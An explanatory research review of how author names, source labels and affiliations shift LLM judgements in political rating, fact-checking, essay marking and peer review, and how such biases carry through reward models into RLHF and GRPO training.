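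Labels that identified the author only as a human or a machine made almost no difference. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, crediting a language model lowered Mistral's average agreement by 0.85 percentage points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok's by 0.34, and raised o3-mini's by 0.60. These small differences are statistically significant because there were so many ratings.

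The label "a person from China" had a much larger effect. It lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on three geopolitical topics: Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. Although these topics make up only an eighth of the statements, they account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop. On the same topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

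The effect also depended on the topic. The researchers saw no penalty for Chinese authors on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed with texts about Gaza slightly more when they were attributed to a Chinese author than when they had no label. On healthcare, the penalty applied to Americans instead. Grok rated one statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". DeepSeek's rating of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese author.

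In both cases, the model explained that the statement did not fit the author's country. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models infer what a person from that country would be expected to think, then judge the text against it. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, and each model rated each statement only once per label, so the averages are more reliable than any single drop. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary for the public, recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source, which is a sensible check if the user repeats each version a few times to allow for random variation.

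### Expected positions and named politicians

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, also interprets the China result as a mismatch between source and position. The paper describes a test that crosses two sources with two arguments. If a model simply preferred one source, that source would have the same advantage with both arguments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of two arguments about US AI policy from 0 to 1, with the arguments attributed to an anti-war group and a Republican student group.

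| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The CODEPINK label lowered the score by 0.28 points on the argument that CODEPINK would be unlikely to make, and did not lower it on the other. Loi found smaller effects of this kind with German and Swiss sources in GPT-6 Sol and two Claude models, but not in GPT-4o. A mismatch between source and argument can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also treated two German groups on the same side of a debate differently. Those groups also differ in fame and expertise, and the test did not separate these factors.

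In an earlier and less controlled audit, Loi used the names of German politicians. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing. It gave the argument 0.65 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, and 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the argument did not fit her party's usual view. In another conversation, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 with no author to 0.75 with Lindner as the author. The model reasoned that the case must be strong if it had changed Lindner's mind. It therefore treated a surprising position as a reason for doubt in one conversation and for trust in the other. Loi presented the names one after another within each conversation, so their order may also have affected the scores.

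A much larger test came out shortly before Spain's general election of November 2026. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of the three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. They then showed each post to a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with no author and under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it. The model played several hundred invented citizens and indicated whether each would support the post, reject it or stay neutral.

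Naming Pedro Sánchez (centre-left) or Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) lowered the average answer by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), and naming Santiago Abascal (radical right) lowered it by 0.19. A drop of 0.10 is equivalent to one answer in ten moving down a single step, such as from support to neutral. Left-wing citizens penalised Sánchez least and right-wing citizens penalised Feijóo least, although the prompt did not state anyone's ideology.

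The gap between names is again the safer measure, and it is 0.09 between Abascal and the other two. Mismatch between post and name probably contributes here too. By a rough keyword check, 46% of the posts were implausible under at least one of the names, such as a post defending the government under an opposition leader's name.

All these tests measure agreement, strength or support, and a model could change its rating of any of these without changing whether it judges the claim true. Automated fact-checkers are sometimes given the speaker's name. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes a "statement originator" field beside each claim and asks for a rating from "True" to "Pants on fire". Changing only the name in that field would show whether models rate the same claim as more truthful when it comes from one politician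 rather than another, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### False claims with a trusted source

The evidence on truth judgments is better for sources described by type rather than by name. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took questions that models had answered correctly, added one note endorsing a wrong answer, and credited it to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers. Notes that sounded more authoritative changed more of them.

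Sycophancy toward users doesn't explain why models defer to sources. When Kumar removed a pattern of internal activity linked to deferring to sources from three families of open-weight models, their compliance with false source notes fell by 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing the pattern linked to deferring to users had a far smaller effect. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave its deference to sources largely intact.

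*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for arithmetic. All nine models tested adopted a wrong number more often when the prompt credited it to a tool instead of the user, but the choice of tool made little difference. A user could get some of the same effect by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is". The models had no evidence that anyone had used a calculator, so they were responding to a description of the source.

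A source can also gain influence by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models weighed four sources against one another. A source that gave no support for its claim got at most 25% of the influence, the share it would have under equal weighting. When it added a method and statistics, its share rose to between 77% and 92% in questions about marketing and public health. Impossible statistics worked about as well in those questions, so the models were not checking the numbers. Source cues also affect people, and in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) they biased people's judgments of fallacies more than language models'.

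### Swapping reliability labels in a fact-checker

In these experiments, the source was often the only reason to believe the claim. A fact-checker usually has evidence to read as well, and some systems also give it a reliability label for each website. Su and colleagues built TRUSTSWAP to test how models use these labels. It swaps the HIGH and LOW labels and leaves every evidence text and source name unchanged.

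For each claim, the model returns a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence from 0 to 1, and a yes-or-no answer on whether it needs more evidence. Su and colleagues' rule allows source labels to change the confidence and the request for evidence, but never the verdict. They argue that a label is not part of the evidence and can be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. They also argue that the other two outputs can already record doubt, so keeping the verdict fixed loses no information.

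The test used 1,584 claims from three datasets and two versions of the prompt. The models were the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, each before and after reinforcement learning, and Veri-R1, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to check claims. All ran with settings that remove random variation. Su and colleagues counted a verdict as confident if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 either before or after the swap.

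Confidence and requests for evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts also changed. The table shows the share of confident verdicts that changed in the main setting, which used real-world claims and a prompt that explained the labels without giving advice.

| Model | All changes | Reversals | To or from "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
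| Qwen3-4B, after training | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Across all datasets and prompts, the flip rate ranged from 4% to 23% for the Qwen3 models and from 16% to 50% for Veri-R1. The highest rate for each came from the second prompt, which advised the model to request more evidence instead of giving a verdict when it had only weak sources, so some of those flips reflect the model following that advice.

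One of the two published examples is the claim that ICE, the US immigration agency, removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. The trained 4B model output "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 when both labels were HIGH. When both were LOW, it output "not enough information" with a request for more evidence, and its confidence fell to between 0.3 and 0.5. Most changes were abstentions like this one.

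In the other example, the claim was that mourners did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. According to one piece of evidence, the church would admit only 240 people because of social distancing. Another, from Facebook, reported that the pastor had mentioned social distancing. When the label on the Facebook evidence changed from LOW to HIGH, the verdict changed from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times.

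"Refutes" is the correct answer in the Lewis case, so the swap corrected the verdict. A flip rate measures how much verdicts depend on the label, not how much accuracy is lost. For the trained 4B model in the main setting, the swap lowered accuracy on true claims from 49.2% to 45.2% and barely changed it on false claims.

The test also doesn't measure the effect of the source names, which stayed in place. A model that trusted ice.gov because of its name could ignore the label and appear unbiased.

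### Why training made the larger model more sensitive

Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's flip rate by 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points across all six combinations of dataset and prompt. In every combination, all five training runs ended with a higher flip rate than the untrained model. The reward covered only answer format, verdict correctness and evidence citation, not trust.

One possible explanation is the makeup of the 311 training claims. The correct answer was "refutes" for every claim with a LOW source, and claims with the other two answers had only HIGH sources. A model could earn some reward by answering "refutes" whenever the source was LOW, just as fake-news detectors learned to rely on a politician's name.

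However, the 8B model did not simply learn to link LOW with "refutes". That link should make it reverse more verdicts when labels are lowered, but reversals decreased or stayed level in all six combinations. The whole increase in its flip rate came from abstentions, although the training claims never paired LOW with "not enough information". The 4B model trained on the same claims, but its flip rate changed little, rising in some combinations and falling in others.

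Another possibility is that training made the 8B model more likely to abstain in general. In the main setting, its share of "not enough information" answers rose from 16% to 26%. If more of its verdicts were already close to an abstention, a lower label would more often change them to one. Su and colleagues suggest training on data in which labels and verdicts are unrelated. This would help separate the two explanations, because a general tendency to abstain should remain after such training.

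### Should weak sources change a verdict?

One could argue instead that a careful reader should withhold a verdict when only weak sources are available. If so, the model was right to abstain about ICE after the labels changed to less reliable sources, and the rise in the 8B model's flip rate may not be a fault.

To calculate which changes in judgment a source's reliability could justify, suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone reads the evidence. Suppose also that HIGH sources are right 95% of the time, MEDIUM sources 80% and LOW sources 60%, and that their errors are independent.

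| Evidence before the swap | Probability that the claim is true | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two HIGH sources for the claim | 0.997 | 0.69 |
| One HIGH source for, one LOW against | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| One HIGH source for, one MEDIUM against | 0.83 | 0.27 |

A reader who needs to be 90% sure to give a verdict would accept the claim in the first row before the swap and abstain after it. In the second row, the swap justifies reversing the verdict, because the sources disagree and the swap changes which one deserves more trust. If the sources agree, lowering their labels can weaken the evidence for a claim but can't turn it into evidence against the claim, unless LOW sources are wrong more often than right.

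Su and colleagues regard reversals as errors under either rule. They argue that no weighing of sources could explain the 74% of the trained 4B model's reversals that occurred where the swap lowered every HIGH label and raised no others. But weighing sources could explain some of these, because the evidence may also include MEDIUM sources, whose labels stay the same, as in the third row. The scientific claims are probably a cleaner test, since their evidence came from research abstracts. The Qwen3 models reversed between 0% and 3.1% of their confident verdicts on those claims, which is low but still hard to defend.

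Under the rival rule, that weak sources should lead to abstention, a model should abstain in most cases where all its sources drop to LOW. But in the main setting, the Qwen3 models kept at least 85% of their confident verdicts after the swap. The models seem to follow neither rule consistently.

The stricter rule has some practical advantages. The labels came from a list of about 150 websites, a media-rating service and simple rules for government and university addresses. They rate whole websites, so a post by the church itself and a stranger's rumour would both be LOW on Facebook. An attacker who could lower labels could also stop the fact-checker from confirming anything. But a verdict of "supports" with a confidence of 0.3 will mislead readers who see only the verdict. Su and colleagues would allow abstentions where human fact-checkers review them, and apply the stricter rule where verdicts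 go straight to the public or someone could tamper with the labels.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The question in the prompt was whether the evidence supports the claim, and 5,396 removals support "thousands" regardless of how reliable ice.gov is. Whether ICE removed that many people is a separate question, which depends on how far to trust the agency's count. Loi similarly distinguishes verification, where a reader can inspect the reasoning directly, from testimony, where the reader has to rely on the source. A fact-checker could answer both questions and use the reliability label only for the second.

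Even for testimony, one label per website is too crude, because a source's credibility also depends on what it is claiming. ICE has an interest in reporting high numbers, so an admission that it had missed its target would deserve more trust than a claim that it had succeeded. Loi would trust such admissions more, but only if the source really made the statement, the statement really went against the source's interests, and there is enough context to judge whether it did.

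Loi therefore wants models to separately assess the argument, the credibility of the source and the likelihood that the source said it. GPT-6 Sol's written assessment of the national-security argument included doubt about whether CODEPINK had made it. That doubt was reasonable, since the researcher had invented the attribution, but it didn't justify rating the argument itself 0.28 points lower.

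## Does the author's name change the mark an AI judge gives?

A judge that marks an essay for its writing has everything it needs on the page, so the author's name should make no difference to the mark. Popov tested whether it does, using four texts written without help from AI: an assignment for a teaching certificate, part of a popular book, an article about junior chess in Wales, and a 340-word answer to an economics exam question. None had appeared online, so the judges could not already know who wrote them.

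GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each text's writing quality from 0 to 10. Each text appeared under six filenames, one neutral and five that each credited Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This produced 10,944 scores. The table shows each label's average effect compared with the neutral filename, calculated from Popov's results.

| Filename credits | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
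|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| A rival family | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

Naming an author changed scores by less than 0.3 points. Every judge gave higher scores to texts credited to a person, though Argon's increase for Chen was slight. Sonnet raised its scores about as much for texts credited to an AI model, so it seems to have responded mainly to the presence of a name. The judges showed no common preference for their own family's label over a rival's.

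### Effects that change from one text to the next

The averages hide much larger effects on single texts. This table shows how a rival family's label changed the score of each text.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Book | −0.12 | +0.52 | −0.24 |
| Chess article | +0.01 | +0.77 | −0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.05 | −0.07 | −0.28 |

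Sonnet's average of +0.28 isn't representative of any of the four texts. Its preference between its own label and a rival's varied just as much from text to text. Crediting Claude instead of a rival lowered the book's score by 0.56 points and raised the exam answer's by 0.75. The largest gap between any two labels on the same text was 0.85 points, in Sonnet's scores for the book. That is almost half the 1.9-point gap between Sonnet's average scores for the best and worst texts.

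Sonnet also used few distinct scores, and three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of its answers. The average rise of 0.28 is therefore closer to one answer in four moving up to the next of these values than to every score rising by 0.28.

Four texts by one author might be unusual, so Popov ran a second experiment with 90 texts by AI models. Models from the three families each wrote 30 texts, one per brief, on subjects such as inflation, coffee and a road trip in Spain. The same three judges scored every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, including one that credited "Catherine" and one that only added "v2", for a total of 25,920 scores. All three judges scored texts lower when the filename credited an AI model instead of a person, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average.

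Popov then split the label effects into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a document-specific part. If $b_{dl}$ is the effect of label $l$ on text $d$, measured from that text's average over all labels, then

$$b_{dl} = m_l + e_{dl}, \qquad \text{persistent share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where $m_l$ is the label's average effect across texts and $e_{dl}$ is the remainder. For Sonnet and the four human-written texts, the persistent part had a standard deviation of 0.11 points and the document-specific part 0.22. The share is therefore about $0.11^2/(0.11^2 + 0.22^2)$, or one fifth. The table gives the shares after a correction for random variation between repeated scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

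| Judge | Four human-written texts | 90 AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51–95) | 64% (59–70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10–88) | 18% (13–26) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53–92) | 63% (58–69) |

The intervals for the four texts are too wide to show much, but the 90 texts gave similar shares with far more precision. In these figures, the document-specific part is substantial for all three judges but is the stronger part only for Sonnet, although Popov concludes that it is often the stronger one.

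The split shows that a simple correction would achieve little. Suppose a journal measured each label's average effect and subtracted it from the scores given under that label. For Sol, this would remove 64% of the variance due to labels. The typical error is the square root of that variance, so it would shrink by only 40%. For Sonnet, it would shrink by 9%.

The way the judge receives the text may also matter. In the main experiment, the filename was part of the prompt, and crediting Claude raised Sonnet's score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov supplied the same text through Claude's own software, the label made no difference (5.57 and 5.58). When Sonnet opened it as an uploaded file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. Popov tried this with only one model and one text, but the results suggest anyone testing a judge should deliver texts the way real users do.

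### One's own style and one's own label

On these 90 texts, Sol favoured its own family's unlabelled writing by about 0.34 points. By the same measure, Argon favoured its own family's by 0.55, while Sonnet marked its own family's down by 0.28. Labels had less influence than who actually wrote the text. Argon gave its family's texts 0.16 points more when the filename credited its own family instead of a rival, and Sonnet showed no clear difference.

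Chae and colleagues found that, on average, AI judges had almost no preference for their own style-free lists of story elements, although some judges' raw scores seemed to show one. Kimi K2.6 rated its own lists 1.09 points higher than others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's lists highly. Grok 4.3 rated its own lists 0.67 points lower than others.

The judges could in principle have recognised their own lists, since a simple classifier picked the right model out of ten for 51% of lists. The average also does not show differences between judges. When the analysis let self-preference vary by judge, its standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.6 points, so some judges may favour their own choices while others mark them down. That would fit the contrast between Argon and Sonnet.

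Judges scored a list 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six of the ten judges raised lists labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the others.

Chae and colleagues' wording probably gave the label a stronger effect than a filename, because "your own selection" explicitly identifies the choice as the judge's, whereas Argon has to connect the word "Gemini" in a filename with itself.

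Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These shifts could affect systems in which a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the model's context usually shows that it wrote the draft.

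### Famous authors in scientific review

AI reviews have become common in science. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to King and Worthington (2026) in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts. People still make the decisions, and a little AI help may not change them much. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describes a randomised experiment at the ICML 2026 conference in which allowing reviewers limited use of AI had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But when a reviewer relies on an AI model's rating, the model's response to the author's name may also affect the reviewer's judgement.

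Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, tested this with 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They described the author of the same paper, without giving a name, as a less established researcher with few publications, a mid-career researcher, or a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Five models rated each paper on the conference's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

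Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, gave average ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher at the highest reputation level than at the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception. Showing the models the full main text instead of only the abstract and introduction did not reduce the effect, so it was not just a result of having little to read. The exact size is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report an average gap of 0.32 for their standard setup in one comparison and 0.18 for what appears to be the same setup in another.

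The rise was 0.5 points for Opus 5. Ratings move in steps of two, so this is equivalent to one paper in four moving up a step. Moving from 4 to 6 takes a paper from "borderline reject" to "weak accept", and the models' average ratings were close to that step. If all the movement happened there, a quarter of the papers would change from rejection to acceptance. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many did, but the real share is probably lower because some papers must have moved elsewhere on the scale.

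Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, took ten articles from the journal *PNAS* and attributed each to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, then acted as editor and reviewer, giving 402,500 responses between December 2024 and February 2025. The researchers first had to alter the titles and abstracts because the model recognised who had really written six of the ten articles.

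A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, but had no clear effect on how often the editor rejected papers without review. The average effects of gender and race were no larger than 0.3%. However, being a woman rather than a man raised the risk of a rejection recommendation by 1.6 percentage points more at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. That difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

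Showing any author lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, which Howell and colleagues treat as a major finding. But only 500 reviews were done with no author shown, so the difference amounts to eight or nine reviews, and chance could account for part of it.

These small changes in decisions are weak evidence about ordinary submissions. *PNAS* had already accepted all ten articles, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker papers, though they did not test any.

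They also argue that affiliation carries no information about the work here, because the text is always the same. That goes slightly too far, since two identical texts can describe experiments of different quality, and a reviewer can't see the laboratory. But if the model were using affiliation as evidence of good facilities, the penalty should be largest in biology. In the editor's score, it was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7% compared with 1.1% in biology.

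Rospocher (2026), cited by Popov, also found that an author's publication record and institution affect AI reviewers' scores. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, found systematic bias in four models when they attached famous names or invented CVs to abstracts. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, found strong favouritism towards prestigious institutions. Some of this favouritism appeared only in the probabilities that the models gave to each possible rating, not in the final ratings. A paper attributed to a less famous institution could therefore keep its rating of 6 but come closer to getting a 4.

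Two experiments found that an author's affiliation made almost no difference. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, tested five open-source models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models on 165 ICLR papers. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, gave average scores of 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one.

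But the scores from Alharbi's models barely varied with the quality of the papers either. Using the text alone, the models gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The models also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted. We therefore can't tell from these results how a more discerning judge would respond to the author.

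### How much names affect human reviewers

People respond to famous authors too, sometimes far more strongly. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by two members of their team: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or nobody.

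| Author shown | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The comparison used 313 reviews. Smith's name also improved the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. When the invitation named Inoua, the researchers who agreed to review the paper were more lenient, which offset part of the penalty.

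Smith's name raised human reviewers' average recommendation by 1.1 steps compared with Inoua's, if reject, major revision, minor revision and accept are treated as equally spaced. Describing the author as highly cited raised Claude Opus 5's rating by a quarter of a step on the ICLR scale. The smaller effect does not prove that AI reviewers are fairer, because a Nobel laureate's name is an unusually strong cue and Huber and colleagues tested only one paper. The two names may also suggest different backgrounds as well as different levels of fame. A direct comparison would show people and models the same papers with the same author names.

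Evidence from ordinary peer review suggests a much smaller effect on human reviewers. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online before review starts, so reviewers can find out who wrote them. Zhao and colleagues used records of more than 18,000 submissions to compare these papers with others. Papers from prestigious institutions got higher ratings in both groups, but the advantage was larger when the paper was already online. The extra advantage was at most about 0.19 points between the lowest and highest of ten prestige levels. Even that may be too high, since authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions.

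### When a small shift changes the outcome

A shift of 0.1 or 0.3 points matters more when more texts score close to the cut-off. Suppose a judge's average marks for a large set of essays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The table shows how many essays would pass at three cut-offs if a label raised every mark by the same amount.

| Cut-off | No label | Label adds 0.1 | Label adds 0.3 |
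|---|---|---|---|
| Low (two standard deviations below average) | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| At the average | 50% | 58% | 73% |
| High (two standard deviations above average) | 2.3% | 3.6% | 8.1% |

At the low cut-off, the label makes little difference because almost every essay passes without it. When the cut-off is the average mark, a rise of 0.3 changes the result for nearly a quarter of the essays. At the high cut-off, the same rise changes fewer results but more than triples the number of essays that pass. If there are only a few prizes and only some essays carry the favoured label, those essays will win most of the prizes.

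The ICLR records show a similar pattern in human reviews. Among papers posted before review, one extra level of institutional prestige was associated with a 2.5 percentage point higher chance of an average rating of at least 4.5. The increase was only 0.2 percentage points for reaching 2.0 and 0.3 for reaching 7.0. The difference was therefore largest at the middle threshold, where a small advantage can alter decisions. Better institutions may also submit better papers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of reputation.

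Small shifts matter more when a judge uses a narrow range of marks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, human reviewers' ratings of the weakest and strongest groups of papers differed by 3.7 points (2.7 and 6.4), but the models' ratings differed by only about one point. A rise of 0.5 points is small on a scale from 0 to 10, but it is about half the gap between the models' ratings of the weakest and strongest groups.

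A ranking also depends on whether the texts carry the same label. If every filename contains the same name, the persistent part of the effect shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't change the order. The document-specific part remains and can still reverse the order of two close essays. When a developer instead compares two AI models by their average scores over thousands of texts, the document-specific effects largely average out, but a constant penalty for one model's name stays in the result.

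Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation but not the effect of the author's name. If a journal asks Sonnet for one score, a borderline author's result depends more on chance than on a label that shifts the score by 0.2 points. Averaging 16 scores cuts the random variation to a quarter, but the full 0.2-point shift remains.

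## What happens when the judge is a reward model?

A name effect in a reward model can spread to the model trained on its scores, depending largely on where the name appears. Training usually compares rewards among answers to the same prompt, so a name in the prompt that raises all the rewards equally has no effect. But a name that appears in only some of the answers can lead training to favour those answers.

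### From people's choices to a reward

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers to a prompt a rater will choose. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. In the notation of Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y^1$ to $y^2$ is

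$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)} + e^{r(x,y^2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)\big)$$

The first answer's reward minus the second's is therefore the log-odds that the first beats the second. The training loss for each choice is $-\ln\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the reward of the answer the rater chose and $r^-$ is the reward of the other answer. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores one point lower.

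The raters' choices don't record their reasons. Suppose raters pick the answer that names a certain brand in 60% of pairs where the two answers are otherwise equally good. The loss is lowest when the reward model gives that answer an extra $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ points. The bonus is the same whether the raters trust the brand, like its advertising or just recognise it.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to both rewards leaves it unchanged. Rewards for different prompts are therefore not guaranteed to share a scale. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that eight reward models scored expert-written abstracts higher on average in some academic fields than in others. But each abstract answered a different prompt, so the gap does not necessarily affect training.

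### How GRPO uses the rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method. The model in training writes several answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. GRPO then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward for that prompt and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

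Suppose that four answers, A, B, C and D, have a true quality of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The table compares two cases. In the first, a name in the prompt gives all four answers a bonus of 0.4. In the second, only C and D get the bonus, because they recommend a favoured brand.

| Answer | True quality | Reward, bonus for all | Advantage | Reward, bonus for C and D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
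| A | 1.0 | 1.4 | +1.34 | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.45 | 0.9 | −1.34 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.45 | 1.2 | +1.34 |
| D | 0.7 | 1.1 | −1.34 | 1.1 | +0.45 |

The shared bonus raises the mean by 0.4 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.11, so it doesn't change the advantages. The brand bonus reverses the outcome, and training makes the two worse answers more likely.

In this example, the two answers that name the brand get a higher average reward than the other two once the bonus exceeds 0.2, the difference in average quality between the pairs. If all four answers were equally good, almost any bonus would be enough. The two that name the brand would have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the bonus was 0.4 or 0.04, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would come entirely from the bonus. The skincare and battery experiments suggest that brand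 names matter most in such close comparisons. In practice, the answers would also differ in other ways that affect their rewards, which would weaken the effect.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works out what a systematic shift in raters' choices would do if training reached its ideal end point under such a penalty. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

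$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the model at first gives two equally good answers equally often, and one of them mentions the brand that raters chose 60% of the time.

| Strength of the penalty ($\lambda$) | Share of answers that name the brand after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, a mild preference among raters becomes one that the model follows almost every time. These percentages are only illustrative, because real training usually stops before this end point and GRPO rescales the rewards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* likewise treats the size of the increase as something researchers have to measure.

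### Words for groups in the answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others.

One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and some of its lowest to slurs, "Hitler" and words for sexual violence. In another model from the same developer, "homosexuals" ranked second from last, below "jihadists" and nearly every fragment of computer code. Few nouns are good answers to this question, so a low score is not a fault in itself. The first model gave "blacks" and "pathologist" exactly the same low score.

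For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of subjects from Wikipedia. Among more than 7,000 subjects, "Black people" ranked about 203rd with visitors but 6,591st on average with the reward models. The visitors are not a representative sample, and the gap doesn't show that race is the cause, since a reward model might give a low score to any group of people as an answer to this question.

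Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minorities appear unusually often in answers that raters rejected as harmful, the same kind of imbalance that misled early toxicity classifiers. The results of a search for one model's lowest-scoring short answers fit this explanation. "Jews" appeared in answers to both a question about the greatest thing ever and one about the worst, which suggests that the word lowered the score whatever the question. But those answers also contained fragments of code, which would have lowered their scores anyway.

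Common words also earned higher rewards than rare ones in eight of the ten models. The pattern remained in five of them after the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative. The analysis covered words in general, but if the pattern extends to names, mentioning a famous brand would earn a higher reward partly because its name is common.

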